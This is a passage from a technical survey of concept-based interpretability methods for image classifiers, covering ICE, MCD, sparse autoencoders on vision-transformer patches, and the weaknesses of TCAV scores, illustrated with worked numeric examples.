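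The method is called invertible because it can turn the amounts back into activations. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the feature maps from the concepts, ran the rest of the network on them, and compared the predictions with the originals. PCA matched the original predictions best. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts rose, and K-means did worst. With 30 or more concepts per class, using the rebuilt features reduced accuracy by 2 to 5% for NMF and PCA.

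They suggest that where exact explanations matter, people could use the rebuilt version instead of the original network, since the explanation would then describe the model in use. The accuracy figure may be optimistic, though, because the test compared only the top five classes.

### Whether people understand the directions

The grouping method that best preserves the predictions does not necessarily produce the clearest concepts. PCA, for example, describes each feature vector as the overall average plus or minus some amount of each direction, and a negative amount of a pattern is hard to show in a picture.

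Another weakness of k-means is that it separates strong examples of a pattern from faint ones, because it groups vectors by distance. For example, six positions might have the feature vectors (1, 0), (2, 0), (9, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), where the first channel responds to stripes and the second to grass. With two groups, the best k-means solution puts the two strongly striped positions in one group and the two faintly striped positions in the other, together with the grass. NMF describes all six vectors exactly using the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1).

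Zhang and colleagues tested the three options in a study that 157people completed. Each participant saw one grouping method applied to one network and dataset. Each question showed an image with one concept highlighted, and participants chose the matching concept from five in the same class. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored lower. CUB, the dataset in the third row, contains photographs of 200 bird species.

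| Network and dataset | NMF | K-means | PCA | p-value, NMF against K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over K-means was statistically significant only with Inception-V3. With about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real eight-point difference with ResNet50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as those from K-means, which is a fair reading of the averages.

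The researchers used K-means to group positions in the feature map rather than segments. They assumed that the two would give similar concepts and treated K-means as a stand-in for ACE. The study is therefore good evidence about grouping methods, but it doesn't show whether positions make better examples than segments.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, the PCA group reported an average confidence of 78.3% and got 37.8% of the answers right. The NMF group was about equally confident (77.7%) and got nearly twice as many right.

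### Grass at the top and grass at the bottom

In ICE, the rows of $V$ contain no coordinates, and shuffling them would only reorder the rows of $S$. Two patches of grass with the same feature vector therefore get the same amounts of every concept, wherever they are in the image. Fel and colleagues object that ICE finds "localized concepts", so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom count as different concepts, but this doesn't follow from the method.

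The objection would apply to a method that joins all the positions of an image into one long row. Suppose a feature map has two positions, top and bottom, and two channels, stripes and grass. One photograph has grass only at the top and another only at the bottom:

| | Grass at the top | Grass at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| One row per position (ICE) | (0, 4) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 4) |
| One row per image | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 4) |

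Both photographs contribute the same grass vector, (0, 4), when each position has its own row. If each image had a single row instead, the two rows would have nothing in common and would look like two concepts.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that a TCAV concept vector trained on pictures with stripes on one side can respond to stripes on that side instead of stripes in general. Visual-TCAV averages over positions to avoid this.

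ICE may still return two grass concepts if the network represents the two patches differently. Grass at the bottom of a photograph usually has more grass around it, while grass near the top may border trees or sky. A late layer mixes these surroundings into the feature vector. The border of zeros that convolutional layers add can also make the vector depend on how close the patch is to the edge of the image.

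CRAFT would probably hide such a difference, because its crops remove most of the surroundings. Its list of concepts would be shorter, but a user would learn less from it about whether the network treats the patches differently. With ICE, the user could crop the photograph so that the same grass, with the same surroundings, lands in a different row of the feature map. If the grass then switches from one grass concept to the other, the network's representation depends on position.

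### MCD and concepts with several dimensions

ICE gives each concept a single direction, which isn't enough to represent varied patterns like the colourful basketball shirts described earlier. MCD represents each concept as a subspace with as many dimensions as its examples require.

K-means is badly suited to finding subspaces because it groups vectors by distance. Suppose a layer has channels for red cloth, blue cloth and balls, and three positions show a red shirt, a blue shirt and a ball, with vectors (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4). All three vectors are equally far apart, so the two shirts are no closer to each other than to the ball. But shirts that are partly red and partly blue, with vectors like (2, 2, 0), would link the red and blue shirts in one subspace, because (2, 2, 0) is half the red shirt's vector plus half the blue shirt's, with no contribution from the ball's.

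Sparse subspace clustering relies on such combinations. MCD uses it as follows:

1. It takes a random sample of feature vectors from all positions in the chosen images.
2. It writes each vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible:

$$\phi_i \approx \sum_{j \ne i} r_{ij}\,\phi_j, \quad \text{with most } r_{ij} = 0.$$

3. It discards outliers according to the total size of their coefficients, with a cut-off at the 75th percentile, and repeats step 2 for the rest.
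4. It links vectors $i$ and $j$ with the strength $|r_{ij}| + |r_{ji}|$. Spectral clustering then divides this network of links into groups that have few strong links between them.
5. It runs PCA on each group and keeps as many directions as the group seems to need. These directions span the concept's subspace.

MCD uses PCA only to describe the subspace of each group that the clustering has already found, whereas in ICE's PCA option every direction is a separate concept.

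The result still depends on the images. If no shirt combined red and blue, nothing would link the two colours, and MCD could return them as separate concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues criticise ACE for discarding segments by rules of thumb, but they chose their outlier cut-off by trial and error.

Step 2 is slow because it compares each vector with all the others. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) therefore limited MCD to 10,000 randomly chosen vectors per class. Each image has 49 positions, so about 204 images would supply that many vectors.

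Researchers can also compare concepts from different classes by measuring the angles between their subspaces. In their 2022 paper, Vielhaben and colleagues extracted four concepts each for beach wagons, pickups, tow trucks and trailer trucks, and four more from all the vehicles together. The wheel concepts were close to one another and far from the background concepts. A wheel concept found in one class also marked the wheels in pictures of the others. This suggests that the network represents wheels similarly across all four classes, although the classes were hand-picked and people named the concepts by eye.

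### Splitting the class score

MCD splits every feature vector into one part for each concept and one part orthogonal to all of them, called the orthogonal complement. Multiplying each part by the class weights gives its contribution to the score.

Take a class with the weights (3, 4), one concept along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1). An image whose average feature vector is (5, 2) splits into 3 × (1, 0) and 2 × (1, 1):

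| Concept | Part of the feature vector | Activation (length of the part) | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 3 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 9 |
| Along (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 14 |
| Total | (5, 2) | – | 23 |

Apart from the constant $b$, the network's score is 5 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 23, so the contributions account for all of it. Repeating the calculation at each position gives two maps per concept, one showing where the concept is active and one showing where it raises or lowers the score.

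A concept's activation map and contribution map can differ, just as the concept with the greater activation makes the smaller contribution in the example. Across ten ImageNet classes, Vielhaben and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.45 between the activation map and the positive part of the contribution map. They take this as a successful sanity check, but it is also a reason to look at both maps.

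The split is unique only if no concept's directions can be built from those of the others. If there were a third concept along (0, 1), the part (2, 2) could belong to the second concept or be split between the first and third. Vielhaben and colleagues report no overlap between any two concepts in their experiments. That alone doesn't rule out this case, where no two concepts overlap but one can be built from the other two. However, a layer with 2,048 channels has more than enough dimensions for a few concepts to be independent.

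### The completeness score

To measure how much of a class the concepts cover as a set, MCD looks at the class weights themselves. It splits the weight vector $w$ into a part that lies within the span of the concepts and a part $w^{\perp}$ at right angles to all of them. The completeness score is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2}.$$

Suppose the class has the weight vector $w$ = (3, 4) and the method has found one concept, which lies along the first axis. The part of $w$ outside that axis is (0, 4), with a squared length of 16. The squared length of $w$ is 9 + 16 = 25, so the score is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. A second concept with a component along the second axis would raise the score to 1.

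Completeness depends only on the weights, so a channel that is almost never active counts as much as one that is active in every image. A completeness of 0.36 therefore doesn't mean that the concept explains 36% of each prediction. The concept explains all of the prediction for an image with the feature vector (10, 0), which scores 30, and none of it for an image with the feature vector (0, 5), which scores 20.

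The completeness score also rises with the number of dimensions, regardless of what they represent. On average, $d$ random directions in a layer with $F$ channels give a completeness of $d/F$. MCD needed about 212 directions to reach 0.5 in a layer of 2,048 channels, where the same number of random directions would average about 0.10. MCD's concepts are therefore much better aligned with the class weights than random directions are, but anyone comparing two sets of concepts should check that they have similar numbers of dimensions.

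For the police van class, five concepts reached a completeness of 0.5. They were roughly windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. In the photograph that Vielhaben and colleagues analysed, all five raised the score, while the orthogonal complement, which covered mainly the background, lowered it. MCD doesn't show what in the complement counted against "police van".

Ranking the individual concepts for a whole class is harder. MCD splits $w$ into one part per concept and uses the length of each part to measure that concept's importance. For example, if the concepts lie along (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights (3, 4) split into (−1, 0) and (4, 4). The second part has a length of 5.7, while $w$ itself has a length of 5, so the second concept seems to account for more than the whole. The parts add up to $w$ as vectors, but their lengths are shares of a total only if the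 concepts are at right angles to one another. Vielhaben and colleagues point this out and recommend reading the lengths together with the angles.

### How orthogonal concepts merge an object

Orthogonal concepts would make those shares easy to read, but they tend to merge a whole object into one concept. Different parts of a dog share many features in the last layer because they all support the same class. Suppose the head has the feature vector (4, 3), the fur has (3, 4), and the class weights are (1, 1). Each region then scores 7.

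If the first concept points along the head's vector, the second has to be at right angles to it and can't point along the fur's. Most of the fur's vector then falls under the first concept:

| Region | Contribution of the first concept | Contribution of the second concept |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 7 | 0 |
| Fur | 6.72 | 0.28 |

The first concept is now active over the entire dog, and the second contains only the small difference between fur and head. If the two concepts did not have to be at right angles, the second could point along (3, 4), and each region would get its own concept.

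Vielhaben and colleagues saw this in practice when they compared four ways of grouping the same kind of feature vectors. One of them rotates MCD's concepts until they are orthogonal. The table gives the averages over ten ImageNet classes at a completeness of 0.5. The angle is an average of the angles between two concepts' subspaces, converted from the paper's figures in radians:

| Grouping method | Dimensions per concept | Angle between concepts | How the concepts looked |
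|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 44.2 | 68° | Medium broad |
| MCD with orthogonal concepts | 44.2 | 90° | One broad, the rest narrow |
| MCD with K-means | 74.7 | 48° | Very broad |
| PCA | 1 | 90° | One broad, the rest narrow |

Standard MCD separated the head from the fur in a picture of a golden retriever, but neither orthogonal method did. The last column and the retriever comparison are based on the researchers' own visual judgements, but the results of deletion tests were consistent with them.

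PCA can therefore merge and split concepts at the same time. Its first direction covers what the parts of the object share, and it then takes many narrow directions to describe how the parts differ.

Vielhaben and colleagues label the PCA baseline "ICE", but PCA is only one of the three options that Zhang and colleagues tested, and the one that people understood least. Zhang and colleagues recommend NMF, which doesn't require orthogonal directions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ICE with NMF merges objects in this way.

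### Coarse maps and wide receptive fields

A 7 × 7 feature map divides a 224-pixel image into cells 32 pixels wide. ICE and MCD can't locate a concept more precisely than one cell, and smoothly enlarging the map only blurs the cells' edges. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* calls MCD's regions ambiguous and block-like, which may have contributed to MCD's low score in the paper's matching task.

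The cells also make concepts look more precisely located than they are. A position in ResNet50's last layer has a wide receptive field and can depend on the entire image. A cell that lies on grass may contain features of the zebra beside it, and NMF may then detect some stripes there. Vielhaben and colleagues consider receptive fields an overestimate of the area that matters, so they simply enlarge the map. Still, a bright cell shows where the network stores the information, not necessarily which pixels it came from. To find those pixels, a user would have to change parts of the image and see whether the amount of the concept in that cell changes.

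*CPG-PAD* finds its concept vectors from 64-pixel crops, as CRAFT does, and then calculates how much of each concept is present at every position in the complete image. The crops make it clearer what a concept shows, and the positions give a map without further passes through the network. But because the crops lack surroundings, the vectors may fit the features of a complete image less well.

### Exact results only before a linear layer

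The weights in ICE and the contributions in MCD are exact only when nothing but pooling and a linear layer follows the feature map. ResNet50 and Inception-V3 meet this condition, as does Swin, a vision transformer that averages over positions. VGG-16 and transformers that predict from a single summary token don't. MCD can also handle Swin's negative activations, which standard NMF can't.

At earlier layers, ICE estimates a concept's weight by averaging derivatives over images and positions, so the weight may not fit any single image. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest approximating the rest of the network with a linear model around each image, though the resulting contributions would be approximate.

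This creates a trade-off with cell size. One block earlier, ResNet50 has a 14 × 14 feature map, with cells 16 pixels wide. Vielhaben and colleagues used that layer in their 2022 paper and had to estimate each concept's relevance with a separate attribution method.

Flat subspaces may also be the wrong shape for concepts at earlier layers. Suppose that as a car turns from a front view to a side view, its feature vector moves along an arc from (5, 0) through (3, 4) to (0, 5). The smallest subspace that contains the arc is the whole plane, which also includes vectors such as (1, 1) that no view of the car produces. A linear final layer can't use such curves, but the nonlinear layers that follow an earlier layer can. *Beyond Scalars* (2024) therefore defines a concept as a curved surface, represented by the feature vectors that lie on it. It warns that assuming a simpler shape distorts measurements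 of how close a feature vector is to a concept.

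## Sparse autoencoders trained on image patches

ICE and MCD usually describe one class with a few concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can start from the same kind of table, but it learns thousands of concept vectors from a whole dataset, so one wheel concept can apply to every class that has wheels.

Researchers developed the technique for language models and now apply it mostly to vision transformers. These networks keep a feature vector for each patch at every layer, so the patches serve as the regions and nobody has to choose segments or crops.

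The full set of concept vectors is called a dictionary. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) learned 32 concepts per channel for three versions of CLIP, which gave dictionaries of 24,576 or 32,768 concepts. They sampled four random patches from each ImageNet training image, whereas *Archetypal SAE* used every patch. For DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, that meant over 250 million patches in each of 50 passes through the data.

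### Encoder, decoder and sparsity rule

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns a patch's feature vector $h$ into a list of amounts $z$, one per concept, and the decoder rebuilds the feature vector from those amounts:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e(h - b)), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b.$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the concept vectors, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss

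$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for every unit of every concept, which pushes most amounts to zero.

Suppose a layer with two channels has to represent three concepts, with vectors (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for grass and (0.6, 0.8) for wheels, and the offset is zero. A wheel patch has the feature vector (3, 4). The SAE could describe it as 5 units of wheels, or as 3 of stripes and 4 of grass. Both rebuild the patch exactly, but with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the sparsity penalty is 0.5 for the wheel description and 0.7 for the other, so training favours the single concept.

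The penalty also makes the amounts slightly too small. The lowest loss for this patch comes from 4.95 units of wheels, not 5. Many newer SAEs therefore drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest amounts, a rule called TopK. If the encoder multiplies each patch by the same three vectors and $K$ is 1, the results are:

| Patch | Feature vector | Stripes, grass, wheels before the rule | Amount kept | Rebuilt vector |
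|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra skin | (4, 0) | 4, 0, 2.4 | 4 stripes | (4, 0) |
| Field | (0, 3) | 0, 3, 2.4 | 3 grass | (0, 3) |
| Wheel | (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | 5 wheels | (3, 4) |

Without the rule, the wheel patch would come out as (6, 8), because all three concepts would add to it.

In this example, a patch that actually contained 3 units of stripes and 4 of grass would have the same feature vector as the wheel, so the SAE would misclassify it as a wheel. Such coincidences should be rarer in a layer with hundreds of channels, where concepts can be farther apart in feature space, but the method still relies on each patch containing few concepts.

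Ro and colleagues used the BatchTopK variant, which applies the limit to a whole batch of patches. With $K$ = 30 and 1,000 patches, it keeps the 30,000 largest amounts, so a crowded patch might use 50 concepts and a patch of sky only five. Some concepts may stop being used during training, so an extra loss term revives them by fitting them to the remaining error.

### One problem under four constraints

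Fel and colleagues included SAEs in their general formula, $A \approx UV^{\top}$. Each method minimises the same squared error under its own constraints on the concept vectors $V$ and the amounts $U$:

| Method | Constraint | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of $U$ is a single 1 and otherwise zeros | A region belongs to one concept, and the amount is always the same |
| PCA | $V^{\top}V = I$ | Concept vectors are at right angles, and amounts can be negative |
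| NMF | $U \ge 0$ and $V \ge 0$ | A region is a sum of parts that can't cancel out |
| SAE | $U = \psi(A)$, with at most $K$ non-zero amounts per region | A network $\psi$ picks a few concepts from a large dictionary |

Methods with looser constraints can fit the data better. On ResNet50's last layer, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means. But PCA used every concept in every region, while 44% of the concept amounts were zero for NMF and 95% for K-means. The comparison did not include SAEs.

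NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem for every new image to find how much of each concept its patches contain, whereas an SAE's encoder needs only one matrix multiplication and the sparsity rule. An SAE can also learn from one batch at a time, which makes it practical to train on hundreds of millions of patches.

### Why the brightest patch may not contain the evidence

Users usually interpret an SAE concept by looking at the patches where its activation is highest. But a transformer's attention layers mix information between all the patches, so by a late layer, the feature vector of a patch of floor may encode something on the other side of the picture.

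Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a concept in CLIP that they named "Despair". In one image, the patch where it activated most strongly was on the background floor. They traced the activation back through the network with a version of LRP for transformers and found that it came from spilled pills. According to them, the concept activates only when pills appear together with a frowning face.

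The researchers trained an SAE on each layer and inspected the first 100 concepts by hand, counting those whose brightest patches were outside the traced evidence. Such concepts were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22. The researchers acknowledge that the count depends on their judgement, but it suggests that the usual way of showing concepts works for most concepts.

Another test of the tracing method started with a blank image and inserted patches in order of importance. Ordering the patches by traced contribution restored the concept's activation faster than ordering them by brightness. The mostly blank images may have introduced some missingness bias.

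The same group extended this work in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). The patches that activated one concept most strongly seemed arbitrary, but tracing the evidence for it revealed three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. They named the concept "Three". No patch, segment or crop would make such a concept obvious, because the evidence is spread over separate objects. Concepts found in the class token, which summarises the whole image, have no corresponding patch.

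### Concepts that move when the picture shifts

Ro and colleagues measured how much concepts depend on context by cutting two overlapping crops from an image, one shifted a single patch to the right and down. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, and only their positions and the strip along the edge differ. If a concept depends on what a patch contains, it should activate on the same content in both crops.

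Ro and colleagues measure how far a concept's activation has to move to turn one map into the other, divide that distance by the diagonal of the shared area, and average over five images. In CLIP-B/16, the shared area is 13 × 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. A concept whose activation moves five patches sideways scores 5 / 18.4 = 0.27. They count any concept scoring above 0.14 in this model as dependent on context.

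They then removed one group of concepts at a time and trained a linear classifier on what was left:

| Version of CLIP | Context-dependent concepts | ImageNet accuracy with everything | Without context-dependent concepts | Without local concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 7,247 of 24,576 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| L/14 | 4,881 of 32,768 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| L/14-336px | 10,445 of 32,768 | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

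Local concepts mattered most for labelling every pixel. Removing them cut the segmentation score for B/16 from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the context-dependent ones left it almost unchanged at 26.0. The classification results are harder to interpret. The local group is at least twice as large, so removing it should worsen the results more. Yet in the last model, removing either group improved them. Removal may make the vectors easier for a linear classifier to use.

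The context-dependent concepts are concentrated in a few unusual patches. Some transformers produce patch vectors that are much longer than the rest, often in plain background, and seem to use them to store information about the whole image. In B/16, the average activation of the context-dependent group was 83.5 on these patches and 1.7 on the others. A user who looks at the patches where such a concept is most active will see bits of sky or wall and may wrongly conclude that it represents background.

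Long vectors can also affect training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) singles out DINOv2 patches whose vectors are over ten times the median length. The loss squares the error, so a 10% error on such a patch adds at least 100 times as much to the loss as a 10% error on a typical one. The SAE may therefore use many of its concepts for a few background patches. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trains separate SAEs for the long vectors and the ordinary ones, which should prevent this.

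### SuperActivators

Even if activations are this unreliable for locating a concept, they may still show whether an image contains it. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, tested this mainly with concept vectors learned from labelled examples. On a dataset of labelled surfaces, they set an activation threshold that only 2% of unrelated patches exceeded. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the patches showing the concept exceeded it, but most images containing the concept had at least one patch that did.

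They call these extreme patches SuperActivators. Their explanation is that some attention heads both detect a concept and write it back into the patches, which widens the gaps between patches that already have high activations. To detect a concept, they check only whether the strongest patch passes a threshold. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many detections are right with how many true cases are found (1 is perfect):

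| Dataset and type of concept vector | Strongest patch | Average over patches | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, labelled examples | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Pascal, labelled examples | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| COCO, SAE | 0.578 | 0.579 | 0.420 |
| Pascal, SAE | 0.668 | 0.670 | 0.567 |

For concepts learned from labelled examples, detection was usually best when the threshold let through only the top 5 to 10% of activations on patches showing the concept. For SAE concepts, the threshold made little difference, and using the strongest patch worked no better than averaging over patches. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the sparsity rule has already removed the weak activations that make averaging unreliable. The SAE results come from CLIP and the others from a version of Llama, so the lower SAE scores don't show that SAE vectors are worse.

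High activations are therefore good evidence that an image contains a concept, which supports using the brightest patches to choose example images.

### Stability between runs

To measure the instability of SAEs between runs, *Archetypal SAE* trained each method four times on DINOv2, changing only the random seed, then paired the concepts one to one and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. With dictionaries of 2,000 concepts, the results were:

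| Method | Variation in the activations explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| SAE with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The paper interprets a stability of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts return and half are new. The average would be the same if every concept returned but pointed 57 degrees away from its match in the other run. The earlier finding that heavily used concepts hardly change between runs suggests that neither interpretation describes every concept.

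The paper's remedy, an archetypal SAE, requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real feature vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the data consisted of (4, 0) and (0, 3), the vector (2, 1.5) would be allowed but (−1, 2) would not. Averaging over hundreds of millions of patches would be impractical, so the method first reduces them to 32,000 K-means centres. The relaxed version lets each vector move a short distance away from the averages.

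This brought stability up to the level of NMF with almost no loss of fit. Part of the gain may come from the concept vectors being more alike, since vectors that crowd into fewer directions are easier to pair across runs. Stable rank, the paper's measure of how widely a dictionary spreads over different directions, fell from 141.6 for TopK to 5.9 for the relaxed version. The paper treats the lower figure as a sign of better structure, but it could equally reflect near-duplicate vectors.

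In another test, *Archetypal SAE* made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object got its own concept. For DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time and the ordinary TopK SAE 81%. The datasets had between 9 and 20 kinds of object. With 20 kinds, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the TopK score is less impressive than it looks, and the gap between the methods is more impressive. The dictionaries had exactly as many concepts as there were kinds of object, a match that can't be arranged for real photographs.

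Instability may also matter less than the scores suggest. Suppose one run finds the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Even the best-matched vectors have a similarity of only 0.71, but both runs have found the same plane. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report that unstable concepts often reflect a shared subspace like this one, and that stable concepts carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Their evidence seems to come from language models. If it holds for images, it supports letting a concept have several dimensions, as MCD does.

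### Splitting and absorption in large dictionaries

A large dictionary can also split one concept into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation in a language model. An SAE may learn separate concepts for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses the general category.

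In absorption, an SAE still learns a general concept, but the concept fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of an SAE that learns one concept for India and another for Asia except India. The sparsity rule encourages this. Suppose a layer has one channel for animals and one for stripes, and a zebra patch has the feature vector (1, 1). Describing the patch with separate animal and stripes concepts takes a total amount of 2, while a single zebra concept along (0.71, 0.71) takes 1.41. Once the SAE has learned the zebra concept, the animal concept can stay inactive on zebras without making the reconstruction less accurate.

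The usual display of top patches can't reveal the gap. For the animal concept, it would show dogs, cats and horses, all correct, and a user might conclude that the network doesn't treat zebras as animals.

To detect absorption in language models, researchers train a classifier for a property with known answers, such as whether a word begins with S. They look for words where the classifier is right but the main SAE concept is inactive, and check whether another active concept points in a similar direction. Photographs with labelled animals would allow the same test, but vision research seems to have no comparable direct measurement.

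Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on splitting, where one human label is spread over several SAE concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, they trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 concepts on CLIP and DINOv2 and compared the concepts with human labels for birds and everyday scenes. For each label, they looked for the best-matching single concept and the best-matching group of up to three, counting a group as active if any member was. For CLIP, groups matched the labels better than single concepts did in every type of SAE they tried. For example, a striped belly might be spread over a concept for stripes and another for bellies.

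A concept could still match a property only because it responds to something that often appears alongside it. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one property at a time, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted, and checked whether the matched concepts switched on or off. If the group of concepts matched to the added property switches on in 40% of image pairs and the group matched to the removed property switches off in 30%, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Untrained SAEs scored near zero.

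Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK on the bird images, the match improved up to 2,048 concepts, while the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, three of the four SAE types declined at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries.

That advice may not apply to SAEs trained on patches. Their SAEs were trained on one vector per image, and even their largest dictionary is a sixth the size of Ro and colleagues' smallest. The edit score also uses at most three concepts per property, so it could miss a property that a large dictionary has split into ten reliable concepts.

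### Coverage and concepts without names

A large dictionary can contain concepts that few analysts would think to test. Among 16,000 concepts for DINOv2, *Archetypal SAE* found one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals, and one that responds to barbers but not to their clients. SLIC and SAM would not reliably segment any of these, and the barber concept also depends on the rest of the scene.

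At one minute per concept, inspecting an SAE dictionary of 24,576 concepts would take about 410 hours. ACE's 25 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would make a list of about the same length and would repeat concepts such as wheels and grass many times. But ACE sorts its concepts by class from the start, while an SAE user has to work out which ones matter to a class.

Many concepts are also hard to name. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE concepts from layer 24 of DINOv2 were mostly active either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. Users may learn little from a single-class concept beyond the class name, and it is hard to describe a concept that covers many dissimilar classes.

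Automatic labels help where good annotations exist. In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on patches from networks that outline tumours in scans. They gave a concept a clinical name if the area where it was active overlapped an annotated structure by at least 50%. Two radiologists agreed with every label they reviewed, but they reviewed only a selection of the concepts that had passed this test.

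Ma and colleagues also used the concepts to predict when a network's outline of a tumour would be wrong, and some of the most predictive concepts had no meaning people could recognise. Discarding unnamed concepts would make the dictionary easier to read but remove some of its most useful information. It is safer to rank concepts by their effect on the output before naming them.

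## Testing whether the network uses the extracted concepts

A concept can be present in a layer's activations without affecting the class score, as grass was for the toy network's police van score. To rank concepts by their effect on the output, researchers change a concept slightly (TCAV), vary all the concepts at random (Sobol indices) or remove concepts altogether (deletion tests). A concept can look important in one of these tests and useless in another.

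### Problems with the TCAV score

TCAV counts the images in which a small step along the concept vector raises the class score. Fel and colleagues object that this derivative gets noisier the farther the chosen layer is from the output. To see why, take a network with two ReLU layers between the chosen layer and the class score. Its gradient is

$$\nabla h = W_1^{\top} D_1 W_2^{\top} D_2\, w,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the layers' weights and $w$ contains the class weights. $D_1$ and $D_2$ are tables of zeros with a 1 on the diagonal for every unit that is active in the image. At the last layer only $w$ remains, so the derivative is the same for every image. Each layer farther back adds another $D$, and a small change in the image can switch some of its units on or off, which changes the derivative abruptly.

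Suppose the score depends on the amount $x$ of a concept through three such units:

$$\text{score} = 2\max(0, x) - 3\max(0, x - 1) + 3\max(0, x - 2).$$

| Amount of the concept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

An image with a concept amount of 1.5 has a score of 1.5 and a derivative of −1, so TCAV counts the image as evidence against the concept. But removing the concept would lower the score to 0, so the concept's presence raises the score.

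TCAV is also unstable for concepts that have no effect. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that more example images make the concept vector more accurate, but when a derivative's true value is zero, any remaining error still makes it positive or negative. Just before a linear final layer, where every image has the same derivative, a concept with no effect would score either 0 or 1 by chance. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) likewise finds that the vector stabilizes as the number of random images grows, while the TCAV score may not. Repeating the training with many random sets, as Kim and colleagues did, helps because the scores of a concept with no effect scatter around 0.5.

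Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the derivative, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a larger $\alpha$ brings the result closer to a yes-or-no vote. With $\alpha$ = 1, derivatives of −0.01, 0.01 and 3 count as 0.496, 0.504 and 0.999, whereas TCAV counts them as 0, 1 and 1. They also recommend training one vector on all the examples instead of training many vectors on separate subsets.

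Changing how TCAV combines derivatives across images doesn't help if the concept vector points in the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that vectors taken from linear classifiers can produce arbitrary TCAV scores. Suppose stripes raise only the first of two channels, while shadows raise both equally. A classifier can detect stripes by subtracting the second channel from the first, so its vector points along (1, −1), although stripes change the activations along (1, 0). For a class with the weights (1, 2), the derivative is −1 along the classifier's vector and 1 along the true direction. The paper recommends vectors based on how the concept changes the activations, and ABC's difference of averages is one such vector.

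The choice of random images also affects the TCAV score. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) calls this choice rather arbitrary and describes an attack designed to push a class's score towards 0 or 1. A score may also hold for only one layer, since *Explaining Explainability* shows that a concept vector at one layer can have no counterpart with the same effect at another.

### Sobol indices

CRAFT avoids derivatives. It multiplies the amount of each concept by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the new amounts and records the class score $Y$. After many repetitions, it estimates the total Sobol index of each concept:

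$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathbb{V}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}.$$

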